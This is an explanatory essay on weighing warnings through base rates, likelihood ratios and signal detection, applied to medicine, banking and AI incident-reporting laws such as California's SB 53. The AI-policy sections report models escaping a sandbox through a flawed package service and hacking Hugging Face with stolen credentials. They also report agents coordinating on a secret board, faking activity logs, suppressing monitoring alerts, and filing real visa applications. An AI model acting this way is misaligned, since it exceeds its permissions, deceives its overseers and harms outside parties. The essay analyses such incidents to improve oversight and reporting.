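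The English clinicians probably took the question more broadly, as asking whether the child was properly ill. But when the researchers counted only gut feelings about children who didn't seem very ill, which is closer to the Flemish definition, they still found no link with hospital admission. There were only 242 such children, too few to tell whether the feelings had a modest benefit or none. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and 26% of the rest, so treatment may have kept some children out of hospital and made correct feelings look wrong. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

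*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a 2019 study of 162 feverish children, found a likelihood ratio of about 3 for doctors' gut feelings, which falls between the two. Junior doctors' gut feelings were worth less than senior doctors'. The doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful, because it did help predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection.

Nurses spend far longer with each patient. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, nurses on four hospital units scored their worry about every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and changed the score when their view changed. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day 0.15% of patients got so much worse that they needed intensive care. After a score of 3 or 4 this rose to 2.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and after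 a 4 it rose to 5.8%, with a likelihood ratio of 40.4. (In their discussion the team mistakenly give the 40 for scores of 3 and 4 together.)

About 97% of the strong worries were false alarms by that measure, but the nurses did far better by another. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 occasions when a nurse suspected that a patient was getting worse, and at least two reviewers agreed with the nurse in 380 of them (77%). Many patients who were deteriorating recovered on the ward, so a measure based only on intensive care could count a nurse as wrong who was right about the patient. The nurses also nearly always called a doctor or another clinician when their worry rose. Such a call might keep a patient out of intensive care or speed up the transfer, so the warning could change the outcome that researchers used to judge it.

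Parents know their children better than nurses do but have seen far fewer sick ones. In *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe their Melbourne study, published in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Hospital staff asked the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before each set of vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing. When the adult said yes at least once, 6.9% of the children went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, a review on Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for children's doctors, reports that 4,721 of 24,239 caregivers expressed concern. Concern was therefore about 2.6 times as common for children who went into intensive care as for those who did not (the likelihood ratio), and about 4,400 caregivers raised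 false alarms.

Caregivers' concern still predicted intensive care after the researchers allowed for abnormal vital signs, though much less strongly, so it added some information that the vital signs lacked. When a child had both a worried caregiver and abnormal vital signs, the worry came first in 19% of cases, typically by about seven hours. The main weakness is that staff recorded an answer for only a third of eligible visits, and nobody knows whether the other caregivers would have been as good at spotting trouble.

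Hilla Pöyry's team at the University of Oulu in Finland surveyed the parents of almost 2,400 children in an emergency department. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (2026) reports that 91% of the severely ill children had a parent who was moderately or very worried. But 82% of the parents whose children were not severely ill were worried too, as one might expect in that setting, so the likelihood ratio was only about 1.1. Roughly a quarter of all the children were severely ill, compared with about 27% of those with a worried parent. The news service HealthDay (2026) made a serious mistake by reversing the 91% figure, reporting that nine times out of ten, children with clearly worried parents were seriously ill. Narrower questions, about whether the child seemed exceptionally ill or something was seriously wrong, identified only about half of the severe cases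 but had a likelihood ratio of about 2.

| Whose worry | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish doctors, after a reassuring examination | 33% | 1.3% | 25 |
| Mayo Clinic nurses, score of 3 or 4 | not given | not given | 18 |
| Melbourne caregivers | 48% | 19% | 2.6 |
| English doctors and nurses | 38% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Finnish parents, general worry | 91% | 82% | 1.1 |

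The Finnish parents had the highest hit rate in the table, but their worry was the least informative. The Flemish doctors missed four of six sick children, but their gut feelings deserved attention because they were so rare. An outsider who hears that an AI researcher is frightened of a new model should therefore ask how many earlier models did not frighten the researcher. A researcher who has worked on ten models and worried about one is more like a Flemish doctor, while one who worried about all ten is more like a parent in the emergency department. The second researcher may be just as sincere, but an outsider can learn little from their fear about what is different in the tenth model.

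A warning also adds less evidence the more it rests on things the listener already knows. Crackling sounds in the chest were the strongest trigger for the English clinicians' gut feelings, and anyone reading the notes could take the crackles into account directly. Similarly, a reader who already knows about the summer's break-outs should not raise the estimate again because an employee is afraid of them. The employee's fear is new evidence only if it comes partly from something the reader hasn't seen, such as a test result from an unreleased model.

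### When to trust someone's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about intuition. Kahneman studied the mistakes of confident people, and Klein studied fire commanders who sensed that a building was unsafe before they could explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting such a feeling. The environment must be regular enough that certain cues reliably come before certain outcomes, and the person must have had long practice at learning those cues, with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure about things they have had no chance to learn.

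The medical studies fit this fairly well. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses watch patients closely and soon learn what happens to them. In their data, reviewers confirmed 79% of the alarms from nurses with more than a year's experience but only 68% of those from newer nurses. Experience made no such difference among the doctors in Flanders. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that the quality of feedback matters as well as the amount. A family doctor who sends a child home may never hear how the illness ended.

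Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

People who train and test AI models get plenty of feedback on how models behave. An engineer can change something in the morning and see by evening whether the model cheats more on its programming tests. Their sense that a new model is behaving strangely therefore deserves some of the respect we give an experienced nurse's intuition about a patient. But nobody has feedback on human extinction, so no engineer has been able to learn which signs come before it. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job and not others, often without noticing the limits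 of their skill. An AI researcher who goes from "this model hides things" to "this will kill everyone by 2030" in a single post may have gone beyond what they have the skill to judge.

The three named insiders from September also differ in what their work could teach them. Coxon worked on pretraining, where the daily feedback is mostly about how well a model is learning. Hubinger and Marks lead safety teams, which probably gives them a better feel for misbehaviour. Staff have now seen several break-outs and can begin to learn what comes before one, but none of the three has had practice at predicting what will happen by the end of the decade.

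Even engineers who work with models every day get less dependable feedback than nurses do. Human bodies fail in much the same ways from year to year, but a sign of trouble in one generation of models may be useless in the next. An engineer who approves a model that conceals its reasoning may not learn of the mistake until something goes wrong.

The forecast of catastrophe could still be correct, but it has to be judged by the argument for it, with little extra weight for the forecaster's instincts. In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos had no experience of a bomb setting fire to the atmosphere, but they could calculate whether it was possible, and other physicists could check the calculation. The argument that AI will kill everyone is less exact, but outsiders can still ask Hubinger which steps lead to his "more than 10%" and how likely he thinks each one is.

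### From base rate to probability

In an invented example, an employee warns that a company's newest model will break out of a sealed test within three months. The company has run 100 comparable tests and one ended in a break-out, so the base rate is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. If the employee's worry is about as informative as a Melbourne parent's, the likelihood ratio is roughly 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%. A ratio of 5 gives 5%, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 systems. A ratio of 25, like that of the Flemish doctors, gives odds of 25 to 99, or 20%.

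| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 36% | 74% |

In this table, the base rate affects the probability more than the likelihood ratio does. Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the probability by 30 to 90, depending on the column, while going from the left column to the right multiplies it by 4 to 12. This is because the base rates differ by a factor of 100 and the likelihood ratios by only 12.5. A tenfold change in the odds before the warning has the same effect on the final odds as a tenfold change in the likelihood ratio, so it makes sense to start by investigating whichever input has the wider range of plausible values.

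For a warning of a break-out, the likelihood ratio may well be the most uncertain input. The company can estimate the base rate by counting its past tests, but even the careful Flemish study left a range of 7.9 to 82 for the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of 1 in 100, that range puts the probability of a break-out, given the warning, between 7% and 45%.

The false alarm rate usually deserves more attention than the hit rate in estimating a likelihood ratio. In the example of the 10,000 systems, the insiders had a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which gave a ratio of 5. If their true hit rate were 100%, the highest possible, the ratio would be only 10. If the hit rate were still 50% but the true false alarm rate were 2%, the ratio would be 25, and an even lower false alarm rate would raise it further.

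Often an outsider doesn't know which kind of witness has given a warning. Suppose an unknown employee is equally likely to be as selective as the Flemish doctors (ratio 25) or as easily worried as the English clinicians (ratio 1.9). The likelihood ratio for the employee's warning is the average hit rate, about 36%, divided by the average false alarm rate, about 11%, which gives only about 3.3. Averaging the two ratios directly would give about 13, which is far too high. Easily worried people give far more of the warnings when nothing is wrong, so a stranger's warning is itself a reason to suspect that the stranger worries easily. Finding out about a witness's past warnings is therefore worthwhile, even when it takes a few days.

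For human extinction, the base rate is the bigger obstacle. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 25 raises a probability of 1 in 10 to 74%, but raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only about 0.25%. Getting from 1 in 10,000 to even 10% would take a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,100, whereas the concern of the most worried nurses at the Mayo Clinic had a likelihood ratio of 40.

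## How reporting thresholds decide which dangers are flagged

The likelihood ratio for the Mayo Clinic nurses' warnings more than doubled when Romero-Brufau and colleagues changed only the threshold, counting just the highest worry score as a warning for the same nurses and patients.

A warning's likelihood ratio reflects two things: how well a person can tell danger from safety, and how serious or certain something must seem before they report it. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, separates the two. A radar operator sees a flicker that could be an aircraft or a flock of birds. If he reports every flicker, he'll miss no aircraft but raise many false alarms over birds. He can reduce the false alarms by waiting for a stronger flicker, but then he'll miss some aircraft. Only better eyesight or a better screen would reduce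 both mistakes at once.

### Two companies that see equally well

Suppose two AI companies each record 10,000 events a year in which a model did something unexpected, and 100 of these are dangerous. Staff at both companies are equally perceptive, and they give every event a suspicion score. Harmless events score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, but the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. Company A reports every event that scores above 1, and Company B reports only those above 3.

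| | Company A (low bar) | Company B (high bar) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events reported | 84 | 16 |
| Harmless events reported | 1,571 | 13 |
| Total reports | 1,655 | 29 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 16% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 0.13% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report | 5 | 118 |
| Share of reports that are true | 5% | 54% |

Anyone who judged the companies by their report totals would think A was 57 times as dangerous as B, although they have the same problems. A report from B is much stronger evidence than one from A, but B doesn't report 84 of its 100 dangerous events.

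The standard measure of perceptiveness is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Company A's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and Company B's is −1 − (−3) = 2.

The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.4 for the Finnish parents and about 0.5 for the English doctors and nurses. By this measure the two groups were almost equally poor at telling sick children from well ones, but the parents had a much lower threshold for raising concern. The Flemish doctors had a d′ of about 1.8, so they were probably better at telling them apart as well as more selective, although that figure depends on two sick children. The comparison is rough because the studies used different patients and different definitions of serious illness, and because d′ assumes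 that the evidence for sick and well children follows bell curves of equal width.

Outsiders can't calculate d′ for an AI company's staff because they don't know the staff's hit rate or false-alarm rate. But they can often find out the reporting threshold, especially when it is written into law.

### California's bar

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

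The definition builds on that of "catastrophic risk." The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

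A breach tested this law within months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other techniques. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

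Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a California legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later said that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results | No, nobody was hurt |
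| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyzes the deception clause, which applies only if an incident meets several conditions. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to obtain stolen answers, which might count as deception, but they might also have been using every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes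 this kind of evaluation is too broad. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an attack with no injuries and limited costs falls far short of fifty casualties, even if it shows that a model can do more than people thought.

Evidence on deception improved after Snow spoke. In late August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) found a secret message board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs look much more like deception of the developer than a clever escape does. But the investigators had agreed to cover only 18 days and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

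Arnold and Llerena object mainly that, under this threshold, a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophe has become more likely, before it must file the report that would start an inquiry into those questions. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced hacking or biological ability, or a failed safeguard.

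### Where other governments put the bar

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have counted it as an incident if a model acted on its own without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not the model deceived anyone. Wiener is probably right, although his bill would also have left room to argue about how much the risk had increased.

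New York's legislature used similar wording when it first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. Arnold and Llerena say that RAISE, California's SB 53 and an Illinois law now define a critical safety incident identically. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report such an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline means earlier reports but doesn't expand the range of incidents that developers must report.

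The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death can be enough, a much lower threshold than California's fifty casualties. The Act's accompanying code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and asks for a first report on these within five days.

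OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research institute GovAI. It's unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, and at least one of the models was unreleased. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with one another.

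The lowest reporting threshold so far is in voluntary guidance that three US federal agencies published in October. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. The Hugging Face breach easily fits that definition. So does an episode in which an Anthropic model, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website.

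### When the bar is too high

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised totals of reported incidents every year from January 2027. If the first total is zero, there may have been no dangerous incidents, or several that fell below the reporting threshold, or some that a company should have reported and did not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't use the underlying reports to check, because the law exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get redacted versions.

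California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to try to get the details. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major lab faces the same problem and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Boone also reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This incident might come closer to meeting the deception clause. The exception for tests would matter less because it happened during internal use, but somebody would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

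Unreported dangers have been studied for longer in drug safety. Trials often enrol too few patients to reveal rare side effects, so once a drug is on sale, regulators depend heavily on voluntary reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with more thorough searches. In the typical study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

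Doctors under-report partly because they set a higher bar for reporting than regulators want. In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009), Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of the attitudes of doctors and other health workers. Nearly all of the studies linked under-reporting to a belief that only severe reactions need reporting, and 72% linked it to a fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. Regulators ask for suspicions because one doctor who sees a patient's liver fail can't tell whether a new drug caused it, but a regulator with thirty such reports may be able to.

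Miller and colleagues (2020) compared reports to the main American vaccine safety database with the number of cases they expected from other data. For anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, the database included between 13% and 76% of expected cases, depending on the vaccine. This variation may do more harm than the low average reporting rate. If doctors reported a steady 10% of all reactions, a regulator could still see that one vaccine caused more than another, but when reactions to one vaccine are nearly six times as likely to be reported, the safer vaccine can look more dangerous.

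The same applies to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more break-outs than most of their rivals, but KQED points out that the others' silence doesn't show that their models haven't broken out.

### When the bar is too low

Punishing people for failing to report can go wrong, as Előd Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a model of the rules against money laundering. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which can't investigate everything and so uses the reports to choose its targets. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

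A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose a bank thinks a transaction has probability p of being laundering. If it stays silent and the money is dirty, the government finds out with probability q and imposes a fine F. A report costs the bank c in staff time. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

p × q × F > c

so its reporting threshold is c ÷ (q × F). With a cost of $50, a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a fine of $10,000, the bank reports anything it thinks is at least 5% likely to be laundering. If the government raises the fine to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and the bank will report a transaction that it thinks has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being criminal.

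If the fine is high enough, the bank reports every transaction. The government is then no better informed than if the bank had reported nothing, because the bank no longer singles out suspicious transactions. The bank also has less reason to examine transactions carefully, since it will report them whatever it finds. Takáts concluded that governments should consider lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $4,950 fee would raise the cost of a report to $5,000 and restore the 5% threshold even with the $1 million fine.

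Takáts thought American experience fitted the model, because fines and reports had risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. American institutions filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000, when few businesses besides banks had to, and about 4.7 million in fiscal 2024. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports at the typical bank.

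These figures don't prove that banks report too much. More kinds of business must now report, and people make more electronic payments. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting the bank, so the 4% figure understates how often they use them. The lobby group also has an interest in showing that the reports are a waste. Weaker penalties, meanwhile, could lead banks to monitor less. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case where American prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. A bank that doesn't monitor its transactions will file few reports, and none of Takáts's remedies would help unless someone checked that banks were monitoring.

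AI companies in California have little reason to flood the state with reports. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that large, and defines reportable incidents so narrowly that lawyers can argue against reporting. The warning about over-reporting is more relevant to whoever replaces that definition. A vague duty to report anything "concerning", backed by a fine that could bankrupt a company, would give every safety team the same incentive to over-report as the bank in Takáts's model.

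### How to read a count of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to avoid monitors. Mills called the problem "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew.

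The number is less alarming given what it includes. It counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. In some of the tests, researchers were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave, to find weaknesses before release. Mills gives the example of a test in Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5.5, in which the model couldn't complete its task without escaping its sandbox and tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Attempts recorded in tests like these are weak evidence of how often models misbehave elsewhere.

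The count also has no clear denominator. Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. "Tens of thousands" of incidents out of "hundreds of thousands" of runs could mean that models misbehaved in about 2% of runs (20,000 out of 900,000) or in 45% (90,000 out of 200,000). Even these percentages are doubtful, because some incidents happened in real use rather than in tests.

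What counts as one incident is also unclear. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one breach, 700 agents or, by Hugging Face's reckoning, more than 17,000 automated actions. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports "at least 80" cyber incidents behind the state's lawsuit. That figure covers one company and mainly attacks on computer systems, so it doesn't contradict Mills. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards exist for AI incidents. Until they do, two companies' totals may differ mostly because the companies count differently.

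Even with these caveats, the number is a reason for concern. An attempt that fails in a test shows that the model will try, and a small failure rate matters more as companies run more agents. Mills also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The company is unlikely to have done that if the number only reflected how cases were counted.

A count can also go up because people have started looking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* describes how OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review records of its own tests, which showed that its models had broken into three real companies earlier in the year. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding. Signal detection theory usually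 assumes that somebody is watching for a signal, but neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic's known breaches therefore went from zero to three in about a week, although its models had become no more dangerous in that time. Its earlier silence had been very weak evidence of safety. A low reporting threshold wouldn't have helped, because an organisation can't report what it hasn't seen. The hit rate is the product of the rates at several steps. If a company examines 20% of its logs, recognises 80% of the breaches in them and reports 90% of those, it'll report only about 14% of its breaches. Examining twice as many logs would double the number of true reports. Detection can also come late. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company didn't detect until late September.

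Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose in South Korea because doctors looked harder for the disease. In *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2014), Ahn, Kim and Welch describe how clinics began to offer cheap ultrasound scans of the neck alongside a national cancer screening programme. By 2011 the rate of diagnosis was 15 times that of 1993, but deaths from the disease had hardly changed. Most of the new cases were small tumours that had always been there and would never have killed anyone.

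The doctors could check their count against deaths, which are hard to overlook. A similar check for AI would be the number of attacks that outside victims discover themselves, as Hugging Face did, because that number doesn't depend on how thoroughly a company searches its own logs. This check is weaker, since Anthropic's three victims noticed nothing. But if companies' own counts rose tenfold while victims' discoveries stayed flat, better searching would be a likely explanation, whereas a rise in both would be a reason to worry.

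### Near misses without the flood

GovAI wants governments to lower the bar. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that companies report near misses, and that the rules cover what models do during training, testing and internal use. It also asks for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, for rules on which data companies must keep, and for a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. (Protection for the individual employees who report is a separate subject, which comes next.)

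Near misses are worth reporting because they're plentiful and people can learn from them without anyone being harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) already treats events that could have caused harm but didn't as incidents. If a government learns only about disasters, it has to wait for one before it knows which safeguards fail. Near misses could also help supply the numbers missing from the base-rate calculation, because someone can count how often a model gets past one barrier, then two, and how often it stops there.

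Takáts, however, worried about having too many reports. In 1931 the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every factory accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later safety researchers couldn't find his data, and nobody knows the ratio for AI. If it were similar, there would be about 330 other reports for each report of a major disaster.

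How much harm this does depends on what the reports contain. Suppose a government office can investigate 50 events a year, and consider again the two companies that detect danger equally well. If the office picks 50 of Company A's 1,655 reports at random, it will find two or three dangerous events. If it investigates all 29 of Company B's reports, it will find 16. But if Company A attaches its suspicion scores and the office starts with the highest, the first 50 events will include about 22 dangerous ones, more than Company B reported in total. The office can also set aside Company A's low-scoring reports and return to them if it hires more people or a pattern appears, which it can't do with events Company B never reported.

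A low bar therefore makes serious reports harder to find mainly when every report looks alike. Aviation copes with a low bar. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and its analysts read them to pick out urgent hazards. An AI office would likewise need people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, includes the method for sorting incident information in its list of early choices that will shape California's system. Arnold and Llerena suggest that less urgent events could go into periodic reports, so engineers needn't write to the government while they are still containing a break-out.

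The federal guidance counts an event as a near miss if it created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident. A lawyer could stretch that to cover every failed escape attempt in testing, and tens of thousands of events would count again. It might be better to count an event only if the model got past a barrier that engineers were relying on, or if that barrier turned out to be missing. The Hugging Face breach would count, and so would Anthropic's three, where the missing barrier was the block on internet access. A failed escape attempt in a test designed to provoke one would not count, though a company could still publish the rate of such attempts.

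Because the company assigns the scores, it could avoid attention by reporting every event and marking the worst ones as trivial. The office could keep a few of its 50 investigations for low-scoring reports chosen at random. If several of those turned out to be serious, it would know not to trust the company's other scores.

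## How incentives shape who warns and who stays silent

A company that marks its worst incidents as trivial does so because accurate ratings would bring in investigators. Its employees' incentives, including pay, stock, friendships and reputation, also affect how often they warn, both when a danger is real and when it isn't. An outsider can get some idea of this by asking whether an employee would warn even if there were no danger, which would mean a high false alarm rate, and whether they would stay silent even if there were, which would mean a low hit rate.

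### Warnings that pay and warnings that cost

Suppose engineers working on new systems judge 60% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones to be dangerous. If they always said what they believed, their warnings would have a likelihood ratio of 12.

Now suppose that warnings pay, perhaps because the engineers also sell protection against the danger. Everyone who believes in the danger gives a warning, and so do half of those who don't. The hit rate rises to 80% (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), but the false alarm rate rises to 52.5% (5% plus half of the remaining 95%). At another company, anyone who gives a warning is likely to lose their job. Only a quarter of the believers speak up, and nobody else does. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the results are as follows:

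| | Warnings pay | Warnings cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 12 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 14% | 57% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 4% | 9% |

A warning that benefits the speaker is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Someone who learns that a speaker benefits from a warning should lower their estimate of the danger towards the base rate, but not below it. Silence reveals almost nothing when warning would hurt the speaker, but it is more informative when warnings are rewarded, because a person who passed up a reward probably saw nothing to report.

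In economics, a costly signal is an act that supports a claim because it would be expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. Only the net cost counts, so an engineer who gives up $500,000 in stock but expects a $2 million offer from a rival has not paid anything for his warning.

A costly signal can only show that the speaker is sincere. In the example, the likelihood ratio for costly warnings is 12 because the engineers are 12 times as likely to believe in a danger when it exists as when it doesn't, and a larger sacrifice could not raise that ratio. If they wrongly believed in a danger in 30% of the harmless cases, the ratio would fall to 2 and the chance of danger after a warning to 18%, however much they had given up to speak.

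When engineers risk their jobs by giving a warning, everyone else is also worse off, because fewer dangerous systems get flagged. Engineers who could speak freely would flag 60 of every 100 dangerous systems, while those who fear for their jobs flag only 15.

### Why people say nothing

People can be deterred from speaking up by consequences milder than losing a job. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common fear was of being labelled a "troublemaker" or "complainer", or something similar (30%), followed by damage to relationships they depended on (27.5%), the belief that speaking up would change nothing (25%), and punishment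 such as losing a job or a promotion (22.5%). A fifth worried about hurting somebody else. One man thought he had a moral duty to speak up for a colleague whom the firm was pushing out, but in the end he did nothing.

The fear of being labeled makes sense, because a label changes how people hear what someone says next. Once colleagues think of Joe as a troublemaker, they may take his question at a meeting as another attempt to cause trouble. They stop telling him things, his work suffers, and he has less information and less credibility the next time he gives a warning.

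The sample was small, and all the volunteers were taking part-time business courses at one university. Many of their concerns were about lazy colleagues or unfair pay, and nobody checked whether they were right. Although 85% had kept quiet at least once, the study didn't measure what share of all concerns go unspoken. The interviews are more useful as evidence about groups. Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken (2000) had argued in *Organizational silence* that such silence is often a property of the whole organisation. Newcomers watch what happens to people who speak and learn which subjects to avoid. A hundred silent employees may therefore be following one example, so their silence should count for much less than a hundred separate judgements that all is well.

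A company with outspoken staff may still have hidden problems. Employees of an AI company, for example, may post freely about extinction but not mention that their own manager skipped a test. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, which pools earlier studies, finds that speaking up and holding back are nearly independent, with a correlation of only −0.15. It also finds that speaking up depends more on whether people expect it to make a difference, while holding back depends more on whether they feel safe.

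### The eve of the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch pad would fall far below freezing overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal in time. They advised NASA by telephone that evening not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

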